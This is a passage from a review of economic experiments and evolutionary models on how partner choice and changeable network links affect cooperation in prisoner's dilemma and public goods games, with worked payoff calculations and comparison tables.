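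With random partners, free riders earned far more than cooperators. Partner choice raised cooperators' earnings in all three experiments and lowered free riders'. The figures for free riders are uncertain because each is based on only 6 to 17 people, and the drop in their earnings was statistically significant only in the groups of five. In the last experiment, cooperators and free riders who could choose their partners earned almost the same.

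Earnings across all types were higher with choice in each experiment, though not significantly so in the groups of five. Mutually chosen pairs became common as the game went on. In the first round, players got the partner they had asked for 5% of the time on average, compared with 72% in the last. Serdarevic and colleagues report that Honhon and Hyndman (2020) found similar sorting when players could end a match, with cooperative pairs staying together and defectors losing their partners more often.

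### Choice between strangers

Choice can also raise cooperation without lasting relationships. Kamei and Putterman's *Play it Again* describes an experiment from around 2013 in which Riedl and Ule had people play 60 prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. Players could not recognise one another and saw only a partner's most recent action. Some had to play with the partner the computer assigned, and others could refuse to play. Cooperation declined in both conditions and averaged about 10%. In a further condition, the computer put players into groups of three, and each player could accept or reject either of the other two. Cooperation rose to more than 50%.

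The freedom to refuse was therefore not enough to raise cooperation. A player with two candidates can turn down a defector and still play that round, while a player who refuses her only candidate cannot. Players then have to compete for partners, and Kamei and Putterman attribute the gain in cooperation to this competition. The result is strong evidence that choice itself has an effect, since strangers who cannot recognise each other have no relationship to protect.

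Kamei and Putterman's own experiment shows how reputation makes such competition work. They had 250 students at Brown University play four ten-round games in sets of ten. Partners again contributed to a joint account, this time from 10 units each. Every round, each player ranked five candidates, and the computer paired players who had ranked each other highly. The five candidates changed at random, so a player's favourite was unavailable 44% of the time, which made lasting partnerships difficult.

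When each unit in the account paid 0.85 to each partner, players who could see every candidate's average past contribution gave an average of 7.4 units, compared with 4.6 for players who knew only what they had experienced themselves. When each unit paid 0.65, the averages were 3.9 and 1.7. Kamei and Putterman did not run a condition without choice, so these figures measure the effect of showing records to people who can already choose partners, not the effect of choice itself.

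A selfish player can benefit from contributing if a good reputation brings her enough extra contributions from later partners. At a return of 0.85, she loses 0.15 on each extra unit she gives. Each extra unit from a later partner is worth 0.85 to her, so she recovers the loss if her contribution brings at least 0.15/0.85 ≈ 0.18 extra units from later partners. At a return of 0.65, she needs at least 0.35/0.65 ≈ 0.54 extra units.

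Kamei and Putterman estimated how much a contributed unit earned from later partners when players could see full averages. At the higher return, a unit given in the first round earned 1.9 units, and one given in the seventh round still earned 0.24, more than the 0.18 needed to break even. At the lower return, a unit given in the first round earned 1.5 units, but one given in the fourth earned only 0.52, just short of breaking even. Players' contributions matched these estimates, holding up for most of each game at the higher return and falling quickly at the lower one.

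Everyone started each of the four games with a clean record, so players could also learn from one game to the next. They learned that building a reputation early is profitable and that others stop contributing near the end. With full records, average contributions were higher in the third and fourth games than in the first, although players also stopped contributing earlier in each game. Four games are too few to tell whether the early stopping would eventually destroy cooperation.

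### Chosen partners against fixed ones

Strømland and colleagues left out fixed pairs. They argued that players who choose need several possible partners, while a player in a fixed pair has only one, so the two conditions would differ in more than whether players could choose.

Hauk (1999), in *Multiple prisoner's dilemma games with(out) an outside option*, gave players the same six possible partners for ten rounds, with or without partner choice. Students in Barcelona played in sets of seven. Each played all six others at the same time and could act differently towards each opponent. Two cooperators earned 5 points each and two defectors lost 1 point each, while a defector earned 7 against a cooperator, who lost 6. In one condition, everyone had to play all six games in every round. In another, players could refuse any opponent in any round, and a pair that did not play earned 0. Partner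 choice here meant only the freedom to refuse, since players could not replace a partner they had left.

Among pairs that played, cooperation was higher in each of the ten games when players had the option to leave, at 39% against 24% in the first game and 55% against 43% in the last. But this measure leaves out the pairs that had stopped playing. Hauk also counted the pairs in which both players cooperated for at least four rounds in a row.

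| Game | Had to play | Could leave, counting only pairs that played at least half the rounds | Could leave, counting all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 36% | 19% |
| 4 | 30% | 67% | 29% |
| 7 | 46% | 77% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 74% | 32% |

The option to leave increased the number of cooperative pairs in the first three games. From the fourth game on, there were more cooperative pairs among players who had to play. Players with the option had quickly learned to shut out defectors, and the pairs they had broken up could no longer become cooperative.

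The option to leave saved players from losses, but probably not enough to make up for the smaller share of cooperative pairs. Suppose that cooperative pairs cooperated in all ten rounds of the last game, and that each player in the other pairs lost 1 point per round without the option and nothing with it. The average player would then earn about 23 points per opponent without the option and 16 with it. Real pairs cooperated for fewer rounds, but players would still earn more without the option as long as each partner in a cooperative pair earned more than about 19 points.

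According to Hauk, players who had to play cooperated partly because they disliked losses. Two defectors lost points every round and could stop the losses only by trying to cooperate. Players who could leave could avoid the losses more easily by leaving.

These results rest on three sets of seven students in each condition, and the sets differed widely. In the last game, cooperation was 65%, 39% and 24% among students who had to play. Among pairs that played when they had the option to leave, it was 63%, 38% and 59%. The results therefore depend both on the choice of measure and on who happened to be in each set.

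Of the 70 participants, 68 at some point treated opponents with the same history differently. Many first tried cooperating with a few partners, then with others once it had worked. This cautious start resembles the one described in theories of trust-building.

In another condition, Hauk raised the payoff for mutual defection from −1 to 1, which made it better than leaving. Cooperation was only 11% in the first game and 24% in the last. A third of the players used the exit in a new way, sitting out the first round and then cooperating. They gave up a point to show that they would rather not play than accept defection. This sacrifice is much like the wasteful gifts in the theory of new partnerships. Hauk did not run fixed pairs with these payoffs, so it is unclear how much the exit helped.

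According to Kamei and Putterman, Hauk and Nagel (2001) compared fixed pairs with two forms of exit. In one, a pair played only if both players wanted to, and cooperation was lower than in fixed pairs. In the other, a pair played if either player wanted to, so neither could leave alone, and the results were better. Kamei and Putterman suggest that two selfish players who can't leave each other may find that cooperating is their best remaining option. This fits the theoretical argument that free exit weakens punishment.

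*The effect of networks on cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Yim, 2023) found more cooperation with chosen partners than in fixed pairs. At Iowa State University, 58 students played 20 rounds in fixed pairs, and 112 students played in groups of 14. The groups played the first five rounds in random pairs. After that, players could see everyone's past actions, and any two who agreed could play together. Cooperation rose after this change, and cooperators mostly linked to other cooperators. However, players in the groups also had 13 possible partners instead of one, could have several partners at once and could look up everyone's record, and any of these differences might account for the gain.

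The evidence that choice alone beats fixed pairing is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it beats random pairing. Players who could only refuse a partner did no better overall than players who had to stay. Gains were clearer when players could also find someone else and knew something about the candidates.

| Comparison | What it tests | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed against random pairs | Longer relationships, without choice | Duffy and Ochs | Cooperation 55% against 7.5% |
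| Chosen against random pairs | Choice plus longer relationships | Strømland and colleagues | Contributions 56% against 42% |
| Chosen against random pairs | Choice plus longer relationships | Serdarevic and colleagues | Higher earnings in three experiments, significantly in two |
| Chosen against random strangers | Choice without longer relationships | Riedl and Ule | Cooperation above 50% against about 10% |
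| Option to leave against fixed pairs | Choice alone, as freedom to refuse | Hauk | Higher among pairs that played, lower among all pairs from the fourth game |
| Option to leave against fixed pairs | Choice alone, as freedom to refuse | Hauk and Nagel | Lower when both had to agree to play |
| Chosen partners against fixed pairs | Choice plus public records and more partners | Yim | Higher with choice |
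| More against less information, all with choice | Records, without a test of choice | Kamei and Putterman | 7.4 against 4.6 units out of 10 at the higher return |

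## Models of 2000 to 2010, how fast links must change

In the earlier example, Dee cooperated if she would lose more by losing Ann than she would gain by defecting, and that comparison set the threshold for cutting links. From about 2000, biologists, physicists and sociologists built models of changing links in which nobody plans ahead. Each player always cooperates or always defects. From time to time she compares her points with another player's and may copy that player's strategy, usually with a higher probability the further ahead the other player is. Between these comparisons, players gain and lose links. Nobody cooperates to keep a link, and links matter only because a player's earnings depend on whom she meets.

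These models measure the speed of link change relative to how often players reconsider their strategies. In some models, cooperation rises steadily as links change faster, because cooperators get away from defectors sooner. In others, cooperation fails below a threshold speed and takes over above it, because cooperators must escape before they start copying the defectors who exploit them. In a third group, cooperation peaks at an intermediate speed, because very fast change also lets defectors leave each other and find cooperators.

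### Active linking

The easiest case to calculate is the one where links change much faster than strategies. Pacheco and two co-workers worked it out under the name "active linking" in Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak (2006), *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*. An unlinked pair forms a link at rate *f*, which depends on how eager the two players are for new links. An existing link breaks at rate *g*, which depends on the strategies at its two ends. If nobody changes strategy for a while, new links come to balance broken ones, and each kind of pair has a link for a share of the time equal to

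φ = *f* / (*f* + *g*).

Each pair forms and loses its link many times before anyone reconsiders her strategy, so a player's average payoff from another player is the ordinary payoff multiplied by φ. Pacheco and colleagues showed that strategies then spread as if everybody played everybody else all the time with these multiplied payoffs.

In an example prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector earns 5 against a cooperator, who gets 0. Every unlinked pair forms a link at a rate of 0.2 per round. Links between two cooperators break at a rate of 0.05 per round, so they last about 20 rounds on average. Links between a cooperator and a defector break at a rate of 0.47 and last about 2 rounds, while links between two defectors break at a rate of 0.2 and last about 5.

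| | Payoff while linked | Share of time linked | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with a cooperator | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Cooperator with a defector | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Defector with a cooperator | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Defector with a defector | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A player now does better to cooperate among cooperators, earning 2.4 instead of 1.5, but still does better to defect among defectors, earning 0.5 instead of 0. This is a coordination game, in which the best choice is whatever most others are doing. If a share *x* of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 2.4*x* and a defector earns 1.5*x* + 0.5(1 − *x*). These payoffs are equal when *x* is about 0.36. Above that share cooperation spreads to everyone, and below that share it dies out.

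With the payoffs of the running example (3, −5, 5 and −3), the same shares give 2.4, −1.5, 1.5 and −1.5. A cooperator then earns as much as a defector against defectors and more against cooperators, so cooperation can spread from any starting share. The result differs because a link between two defectors now loses points for both.

Cooperation can sustain itself in either game if 3 times the share for cooperative links exceeds 5 times the share for mixed links, meaning that a mixed pair has a link less than 60% as often as a cooperative pair. Doubling every rate at which links form and break would leave all the shares unchanged, so once links change much faster than strategies, speeding them up further has no effect.

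Speeding up only link formation brings the dilemma back. Suppose unlinked pairs form links ten times as fast, at a rate of 2, and links break as before. The shares become 0.98, 0.81 and 0.91. A player among cooperators now earns 2.9 by cooperating and 4.1 by defecting, because a mixed link that breaks re-forms almost at once. In the experiments, a rule of mutual consent guards against this.

Pacheco and colleagues also simulated 100 players, all linked to one another, half of whom started as cooperators. Cooperating cost 0.5 and gave the partner 1. With the rates they used, the tipping point was a little over a third of the population. The simulations matched the calculation at both extremes: cooperators took over when links were fast and had no chance when links were slow. The result switched within a tenfold range of relative speed, so links can be much slower than the calculation assumes.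 The review *Coevolutionary games* (2009) also stresses that the effect of changeable links can depend heavily on the two time scales.

Cooperators in this model do well partly because they have more links. When half the population cooperates in the example with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, cooperators have 37% more links than defectors and earn more in total, but they earn less per link (2.2 against 2.5). Cooperation might therefore vanish if players compared earnings per link. Yoshino and Masuda (2010), in *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma on dynamic networks*, found that it can still evolve with active linking, though not on fixed networks.

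*Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2010) changed another assumption by keeping the total number of links constant. Whenever a link breaks, one of its two players immediately links to someone new at random. When links change quickly, the model again has a tipping point, provided that mixed links break sufficiently more easily than cooperative ones. The formula becomes unreliable when links change slowly.

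One of their results is that cooperation needs fewer cooperators to get started when links between two defectors break easily, even though this frees defectors to look for cooperators. Similarly, in the worked example, where a link between defectors pays each of them 1 point, the tipping point would fall from 36% to 18% if such links existed only 20% of the time instead of 50%. With the running payoffs, where defectors lose 3 points to each other, breaking these links would help defectors instead.

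### Links that respond at once

Two analyses from 2026 use newer mathematics to study links that change very fast. Russell, Nugent and Bara let each player choose any level of cooperation between 0 and 1. The strength of a link is always the average of the two players' levels, so it is 1 between two full cooperators, 0.5 between a full cooperator and a full defector, and 0 between two full defectors. Players gradually move towards the levels of others who earn more.

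All players end up at the same level of cooperation, which is higher than on a fixed network where everyone has equal links to everyone. The gain is negligible when the benefit *b* of cooperating is small compared with its cost *c*, and becomes large at around *b* = 3*c*. This is because, under the model's payoff formula, the more cooperative of two players with levels *x* and *y* earns more if (*b* − *c*)*m* > *c*(*x* + *y*), where *m* is the population's average level. Once everyone is close to the average, *x* + *y* is about 2*m*, and the condition reduces to *b* > 3*c*. On the fixed network, *b* does not affect the final level, because every player receives the same benefit from the others whatever she does.

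The other analysis concerns players who learn from their own rewards instead of copying. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, studied players who each cooperate with some probability and raise or lower it according to what they earn over a series of rounds. They compared four rules for keeping a partner:

- stay only if both cooperated
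- stay only if both defected
- always stay
- always switch

In this model, always staying with a partner and always switching both lead to universal defection, whatever the starting population. Switching every round does not help cooperation when players leave cooperators as readily as defectors. Players also do not react to what a partner has just done, so a defector who stays faces no retaliation. The result for always staying therefore does not carry over to people in fixed pairs, who often cooperated in Duffy and Ochs's experiment.

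Staying only with cooperators can raise cooperation only if players differ enough from one another. If all were equally likely to cooperate, the next partner would on average be no better than the present one, and nobody would lose by being left. In a game of two rounds, a player gains from cooperating more if the benefit *b* times the variance of the players' cooperation probabilities exceeds twice the cost *c*. The variance is at most 0.25, when half the players always cooperate and half never do, and even then the benefit must be more than eight times the cost. The benefit can be smaller in longer games, because a good partnership can last for more rounds.

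Both analyses assume that links adjust instantly, so they can show when such links support cooperation but not how slowly links can adjust before cooperation fails.

### A threshold for link speed

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, varied how fast links changed. They simulated 1,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start. Players had 30 links each on average, and the total number of links stayed fixed. Two cooperators earned 1 each, two defectors earned 0, and a defector earned 2 against a cooperator, who lost 1. The benefit of cooperation was therefore twice its cost. According to earlier theory for fixed networks, cooperation among players with 30 links each would need a benefit more than 30 times the cost.

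At each step of the simulation, either a randomly chosen player compared her points with a partner's and perhaps copied that partner's strategy, or two linked players reconsidered their link. A player whose partner defected wanted to move the link. In a mixed pair, the more points the cooperator had relative to the defector, the more likely she was to succeed. She then linked to one of the defector's other partners, which made sense because defectors also seek out cooperators. If both players were defectors, one of them moved the link.

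The ratio *W* is the number of link reviews per strategy review. Cooperators died out when *W* was small and eliminated defectors when it was above about 4. A population of 1,000 players with 30 links each has 15,000 links, and each player reconsiders her strategy on average once every 1,000 strategy reviews. During that time, a *W* of 4 produces 4,000 link reviews, so only about 27% of links are reviewed between two of a player's own strategy decisions.

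The threshold arises because a cooperator next to successful defectors may either copy them or first move her links elsewhere. Defection spreads if copying is faster, but if links move faster, cooperators end up linked to each other, earn more, and their neighbours copy them. Near the critical speed, the few surviving cooperators attract a great many links and become hubs, and others copy them because of their high earnings. At higher speeds, many cooperators survive and compete for links, so none collects quite as many.

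The critical value rises with the number of links per player, because each player has more links to move. It also rises when players copy more readily in response to differences in points, because cooperators earn less at first and so have less time to move their links. Santos and colleagues concluded that the more interactions people have, the more promptly they must be able to choose their partners.

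*The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* (Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues, 2008) lets players differ in how readily they move their links, instead of giving everyone the same speed. Compared with equal speeds, cooperation did worse when cooperators were slower than defectors and better when defectors were slower. Even so, cooperation did better when only defectors moved their links than it did on a fixed network. Defectors who keep moving make the number of links per player more unequal, which helps well-connected cooperators.

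Players in the model could then copy each other's eagerness to change partners along with their strategy. Cooperators became much quicker to change partners only when neither side had a clear advantage. Defectors became quicker at every payoff tested, because any partner they can exploit is dissatisfied with them. When an experimenter raises the updating rate, both cooperators and defectors can change partners faster, and defectors may make more use of the added speed.

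### A steady rise

*Cooperation in Evolving Social Networks* (Hanaki, Peterhansl and colleagues, 2007) presents a model closer to the experiments that followed. Duncan Watts, who helped create it, later helped run the experiment of Wang and colleagues. In the model, a player can cut a link alone, but a new link needs mutual consent. Each link has a cost, which grows with the player's number of links. Players who reconsider their strategy copy whoever earned the most among themselves and their partners. Skyrms and Pemantle had already found in 2000 that how fast links change relative to behaviour matters in coordination games. Hanaki and colleagues varied the ratio of these speeds from 0.01 to 100 in a social dilemma.

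Cooperation was higher when partners changed more often, but the effect was small at moderate speeds. In the regression that Hanaki and colleagues fitted to simulations with costly links, raising the ratio from 0.1 to 10 adds 2 percentage points of cooperation, and raising it to 100 instead adds about 22. Raising the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 1.2 to 1.3 lowers cooperation by 8 points. A straight-line regression cannot show a threshold or a peak. When they split the simulations by average level of cooperation, faster partner change raised cooperation in three groups and slightly lowered it in the group with between 25% and 50% cooperation.

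They explain their results as a trade-off. Cooperators must cut links to defectors to stay together, but they must also keep some contact with defectors to win them over.

An example with one of their sets of values shows how a defector can start to cooperate after linking to a cooperator. Two linked cooperators each earn 1 from their link. When a defector is linked to a cooperator, the defector earns 1.2 and the cooperator earns 0. A player with *k* links pays 0.05*k*². Suppose that a cooperator with three cooperating partners forms a link with a defector who has no other partner. The cooperator earns 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, and the defector earns 1.2 − 0.05 = 1.15. The defector sees that her only partner earns more and starts to cooperate. If the defector were also linked to the other three cooperators, she would earn 4.8 − 0.8 = 4, and the cooperator would copy her instead.

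Cooperation therefore did best when players had few links and their partners did not know one another. When links reduced payoffs only slightly, players formed many of them, and one accidental defection by a well-connected player could set off a collapse of cooperation. Information about strangers reduced cooperation because well-informed cooperators avoided defectors they might have converted. This result depends heavily on the assumption that defectors copy better-paid cooperators. A person who understands the game could see that she would earn even more by defecting against the same partners.

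Hanaki and colleagues list fast partner changes among the factors that keep cooperators together. They note that very fast changes could eventually leave too little contact with defectors for cooperation to spread, but in their simulations faster changes raised cooperation on average.

### Why faster may be worse

In a single model, changeable links can help cooperation at both slow and fast speeds, only at intermediate speeds, or not at all, depending on the rule for who copies whom. Takesue (2017), in *Effects of updating rules on the coevolving prisoner's dilemma*, varied only this rule in simulations of 1,000 players with an average of eight links each. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector earned *b* against a cooperator, and the other payoffs were 0. As in an earlier model by Zimmermann and co-workers, only links between two defectors could change. One of the two left and linked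 to a random player, so cooperators gained links over time and never lost them.

| Who may copy whom | Small temptation (*b* = 1.05) | Larger temptation (*b* = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|
| A random player copies one of her partners | High cooperation even with slow links | High cooperation even with slow links |
| One of a random player's partners copies her | Peak, then decline as links speed up | Links do not help at any speed |
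| A random link, with either player copying | High cooperation even with slow links | Highest at intermediate speeds, lower at very high ones |

Takesue attributes the decline at very high speeds in the bottom row to defectors having more opportunities to find cooperative partners. The threat of leaving failed for the same reason when Dee could replace Ann at once. At low speeds, defectors are stuck with one another and earn nothing, but this rarely happens when links change very fast.

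The differences between the rows have less to do with incentives. A player with many links is more likely to be randomly chosen as someone's partner, and in these models cooperators have more links. Under the first rule, others therefore copy cooperators more often than expected by chance, while under the second, cooperators do more of the copying and so change strategy more often. Takesue tested this by making players ignore points. Even then, cooperation took over under the first rule with only a little partner switching, declined under the second, and neither rose nor fell under the third.

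Santos and colleagues used the first rule, which is a reason for caution about the threshold they found. Cooperators in their model may succeed partly because they are copied more often, so a neutral rule might require links to change faster or produce a decline in cooperation at high speeds. Pacheco and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing players drawn from the whole population, whether linked or not.

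### Telling the predictions apart

Participants in the experiments can change their action in every round, so a higher updating rate means that links change faster relative to behaviour, as in the models. But people need not copy at random, and unlike players in these models, they can cooperate for fear of losing a partner. The share of links reviewed at the threshold of Santos and colleagues (27%) is close to the updating rate at which cooperation held up for Rand and colleagues (30%), but this is probably a coincidence.

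The shape of the curve is easier to test than any particular number. An experiment with one slow and one fast rate cannot distinguish a steady rise from a threshold, since cooperation would be higher at the fast rate in both cases. If cooperation peaks between the two rates, the experiment could show a gain, a loss or no difference, depending on the rates chosen. Finding a peak requires testing several rates, including some so high that defectors can leave one another almost immediately.

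## The experiments of 2011 and 2012, slow and fast link updating

In 2011 and 2012, three research groups ran experiments in which the links between participants could change. One group used a single updating rate, another compared a slow rate with a fast one, and the third tested a wide range of rates.

### Leaving any of three partners

Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011), in *Co-evolution of behavior and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, had 200 students in Göttingen play 30 rounds in groups of ten. Each student had three partners and could act differently towards each. Two cooperators earned 25 cents each and two defectors earned nothing, while a defector earned 40 cents from a cooperator, who lost 10. Half of the groups kept the same network throughout. In the other groups, students said after every round whether they wanted to continue with each partner, and a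 link survived only if both said yes. Students who lost a partner got a new one at random from the others who needed one, and had to play at least one round with the new partner. The students did not know how many rounds there would be.

Fehl's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Experimental and theoretical investigations of the emergence and sustenance of prosocial behavior*, which reprints the study, gives the average number of links of each kind. The changeable networks had 8.9 links between two cooperators, 3.2 between a cooperator and a defector, and 2.4 between two defectors, so students in these networks cooperated in about 73% of their decisions, compared with 48% in the fixed networks. They also earned more, with an average of €19.22 against €16.05. Both figures include the €3 that everyone received at the start.

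Almost half of this gap was present in the first round, when 60% of decisions were cooperative in the changeable networks and 48% in the fixed ones. Nobody had left a partner yet, so the prospect of changing partners must have made a difference. Fehl and colleagues could not tell whether students feared being left, felt safer because they could leave, or hoped to keep like-minded partners.

Students broke about half of all links after the first round and 11% after the last. Cooperators and defectors alike tended to leave partners who had defected. Pacheco and co-workers had predicted in a 2008 model that players who can retaliate against one partner at a time should sometimes keep a defector and retaliate. Fehl and her co-authors explain the difference by the limit of three partners, which means that anyone who keeps a defector gives up the chance of a better partner. Players also lost nothing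 by leaving, because a link to a defector was worth zero at best, the same as an empty place.

Cooperative students ended up in clusters in which their partners were also partners of one another. The clustering score was 11.0, while in simulations where links broke at random it exceeded 7.9 only 5% of the time. Students could not see who their partners' other partners were, so they could not have planned these clusters. The clusters formed because only links between cooperators lasted.

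Part of the gain may depend on the baseline. In another experiment in the thesis, people cooperated less when they played with three partners at once than when they played with one, so the fixed networks were a lower baseline than fixed pairs would have been. This experiment also did not test slower updating, since students could reconsider every link after every round.

### Rare and frequent chances to change a link

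Rand and colleagues compared two rates of link updating. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them play in groups of about 20. At the start, 20% of all possible links existed, so a player had about four partners. A cooperator gave up 50 points for each partner, and each partner received 100. Two linked cooperators thus earned 50 points each, and two linked defectors earned nothing. When a defector was linked to a cooperator, the defector earned 100 points and the cooperator lost 50. Players had to treat all their partners alike, and after each round the game continued with a probability of 0.8.

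In one condition, the computer reshuffled the network every round, and in another it kept the network fixed. In the remaining two, it picked 10% or 30% of all pairs after each round, and one member of each pair decided alone whether the two would be linked.

Cooperation persisted only when links updated quickly, and in later rounds it was significantly higher there than in the fixed and slowly updated networks. Players tended to cut links with defectors and form links with cooperators. Losing links also seems to have changed some people's behaviour. The student newspaper The Harvard Crimson (2011) reported that players who had defected were twice as willing to cooperate after being excluded.

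A rough calculation with the actual payoffs shows why 30% could be enough when 10% was not. Suppose a player in a group of 20 has 3.8 partners, the average at the start. Everyone else cooperates, and whoever gets to decide about a link chooses to have one with anybody who cooperated in the last round and with nobody who defected. If she defects once and then cooperates again, she saves 3.8 × 50 = 190 points, but the others cut some of her links and decline to form new ones. Each of these links can then form only when the computer picks the pair again.

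| | 10% of pairs per round | 30% of pairs per round |
|---|---|---|
| Points saved by defecting once | 190 | 190 |
| Links lost or not gained as a result | 0.95 | 2.85 |
| Cost of each missing link until it is restored or the game ends | 143 | 91 |
| Total cost of defecting once | 136 | 259 |

Defecting raises the player's total payoff at the slow rate but lowers it at the quick rate. The gain and the loss are equal at an updating rate of about 17%. Four fifths of the loss comes from links that she fails to gain, because most pairs in her group are not linked yet. If defecting affected only her existing links, it would raise her payoff at both rates.

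The calculation also suggests that links alone cannot fully explain the result. Defecting saves 50 points per partner, so a player with more than five partners would save more than the 259 points she would lose. Players who collect many links must have other reasons to keep cooperating, such as fear that their partners will defect in return.

Jordan and colleagues found further signs that people cooperated to attract partners. In the fixed and slowly updated networks, defectors were more likely to switch to cooperation if more of their neighbours had cooperated. The researchers concluded that in the quickly updated networks, defectors were fairly likely to switch whatever their neighbours did, which makes sense if they wanted new partners and were not just responding to the ones they had. The evidence is not clear-cut, because when all rounds are pooled, neighbours' cooperation mattered in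 the quickly updated networks too. The effect should be strongest early on, since by the fifth round players formed new links only about as often as they broke old ones. Even in the quickly updated networks, cooperators with many defecting neighbours still tended to switch to defection.

Many readers took the contrast between the two rates as support for the threshold models, although Wang and colleagues pointed out that two rates are too few to show a threshold. The games also averaged only five rounds, which left little time for a modest benefit at the slow rate to appear, so the lack of a significant gain does not mean there was no benefit.

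### Choosing whom to approach

Wang and colleagues tested many more updating rates and let players choose their own partners. Each game had 24 players and lasted 12 rounds. Every player began with five partners, either in four separate, fully linked groups of six or in a random network. Two linked cooperators earned 4 points each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a defector earned 7 from a cooperator, who lost 1.

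After every *r* rounds, each player could make up to *k* changes to her links, either cutting a link or proposing one. Players then accepted or rejected the proposals they had received.

The total number of changes a player could make in a game was

*u* = *k*(12/*r* − 1).

The fraction 12/*r* is the number of blocks of *r* rounds in the game. The formula subtracts one because a change after the twelfth round would have no effect. For example, a player allowed three changes every three rounds could make them after rounds 3, 6 and 9, for a total of 3 × (4 − 1) = 9 changes.

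| Changes allowed per turn | A turn after every round | A turn after every 3 rounds | A turn after every 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 33 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 55 | 15 | 5 |

When players could change links after every round or every third round, cooperation started higher than in fixed networks and stayed between 80% and 100% for much of the game, while it declined in the fixed ones. The increase in cooperation was statistically significant in all six of these conditions and for both starting networks. Average earnings were several times higher than with fixed links. Even one change per player every three rounds was enough to raise cooperation. At that rate, the 24 players could change at most eight pairs per round on average, or about 3% of the 276 possible pairs. This is less than a third of the slow rate at which Rand and colleagues found that cooperation failed.

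Results were weaker when players could change their links in only one turn, after round 6. Cooperation then showed little of the early rise, because players had little to fear in the first five rounds. The gain was significant only in the random starting network and only when players could make at least three changes. The timing of changes therefore matters as well as their number. Players could make three changes per game either by making one every third round or by making all three after round 6, but only the first schedule raised cooperation significantly in both starting networks.

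Cooperation rose with the number of partner changes, but with diminishing returns. Going from no changes to a few raised it a lot, and going from 11 to 55 raised it only a little more. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of a threshold. If one exists in their game, it must be at or below one change every three rounds.

Wang's group thought that earlier experiments had shown smaller effects because players could not choose their partners or refuse proposals. The waiting times support this explanation. With one change per round, a cooperator in Wang's game could leave a particular defector after the current round. In the slow condition of Rand's experiment, players also had about one decision each per round, but a cooperator had only a 5% chance per round of being able to leave a particular defector. The average wait would have been 20 rounds, in a game that lasted about five.

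Wang and colleagues also thought that the two experiments of 2011 conflicted, since one showed a gain in cooperation at one change per round and the other did not. But students in Göttingen could leave all three partners after any round, so their rate was higher than one. The experiments also differed in many other ways, so the different results cannot be attributed to the rate alone. For example, the students in Göttingen could retaliate against each partner separately.

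### How cooperators sorted themselves, and how it ended

Wang and colleagues measured sorting as the share of links between two cooperators minus the share expected if the same players were placed at random in the same network. If 18 of 24 players cooperate, for example, the expected share is about 55%, so an actual share of 65% gives a sorting score of 0.10. The subtraction is needed because the raw share rises and falls with the number of cooperators.

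For most of the game, cooperators were linked to one another more often, and to defectors less often, than chance would produce. They rarely achieved this by cutting links, as only 10% of all changes were deletions. When players could make changes after every round, cooperators accepted about 40% of the proposals they received from defectors and then seldom cut the link, although it lost them a point per round. Most of the sorting came from cooperators and defectors not proposing links to each other. Defectors proposed links to other defectors more than twice as often as to cooperators.

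Tolerating defectors eventually undermined cooperation. When players could make three or five changes per round, almost everyone was linked to everyone else by the fourth round. With few new links left to make, cooperators could have used their changes to cut links with defectors without giving up anything. Instead, cooperators who met a few defectors in later rounds began to defect themselves. Defection spread, and by the end cooperation had fallen as low as in the fixed networks.

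Some decline in cooperation was predictable because players knew which round was the last. They could last change links after round 11, so nobody could lose a link for defecting in round 12. Being able to choose partners delayed the usual decline but did not prevent it.

### What a link is worth compared with no link

Wang and colleagues attributed the shortage of deletions to the payoffs. The absolute size of the payoffs matters once players can cut links, because the alternative to keeping a link is a payoff of zero.

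With the original payoffs, a cooperator who could make one change would gain 4 points per round by linking to another cooperator but save only 1 by cutting a defector, so she did better to leave the defector alone. Defectors gained points from every link and had no reason to cut any.

Wang and colleagues therefore ran 12 more games in which a cooperator lost 5 points to a defector instead of 1, and two defectors lost 1 point each instead of gaining 1. Cutting a defector now saved a cooperator 5 points, more than the 4 she could gain from a new cooperative partner. A player who met a cooperator still earned 4 points for cooperating and 7 for defecting. All players started in groups of six and could make 1, 5 or 23 link changes after every round, depending on the game. With 23 changes, a player could reconsider her links to everyone else at once.

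Deletions rose from 10% to 22% of all changes. Cooperation came close to 100%, and in seven of the nine games with changeable links it was above 90% in nine of the 12 rounds. Cooperation still collapsed at the end, but later. As defection spread, players cut links as fast as they could, and cooperators separated themselves from defectors. Even one change per round raised cooperation far above its level in the fixed network, while 23 changes helped no more than five did. With the original payoffs, therefore, players had not kept their links because of the number of changes they were allowed.

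A cooperator had more to gain from leaving. Suppose she is linked to all 23 others, and three of them defect.

| What she does | Original payoffs | Harsher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates and keeps all links | 77 | 65 |
| Cooperates and cuts the three defectors | 80 | 80 |
| Defects and keeps all links | 143 | 137 |

Cutting her links to the defectors raises the cooperator's earnings by 3 points with the original payoffs and by 15 with the harsher ones. In both cases, she would earn far more that round by defecting against everyone, so the freedom to cut links did not remove the temptation to defect. But with the harsher payoffs, it gave a cooperator who was losing points to defectors an effective alternative to defecting.

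The table makes the same comparison across the experiments. It lists each player's payoff from a link, where having no link gives zero. The last column shows the share of a cooperator's partners that can defect before she would be better off with no partners.

| Experiment | Both cooperate | Cooperator with a defector | Defector with a cooperator | Both defect | Share of defectors a cooperator can bear |
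|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fehl and colleagues (cents) | 25 | −10 | 40 | 0 | 71% |
| Rand and colleagues | 50 | −50 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
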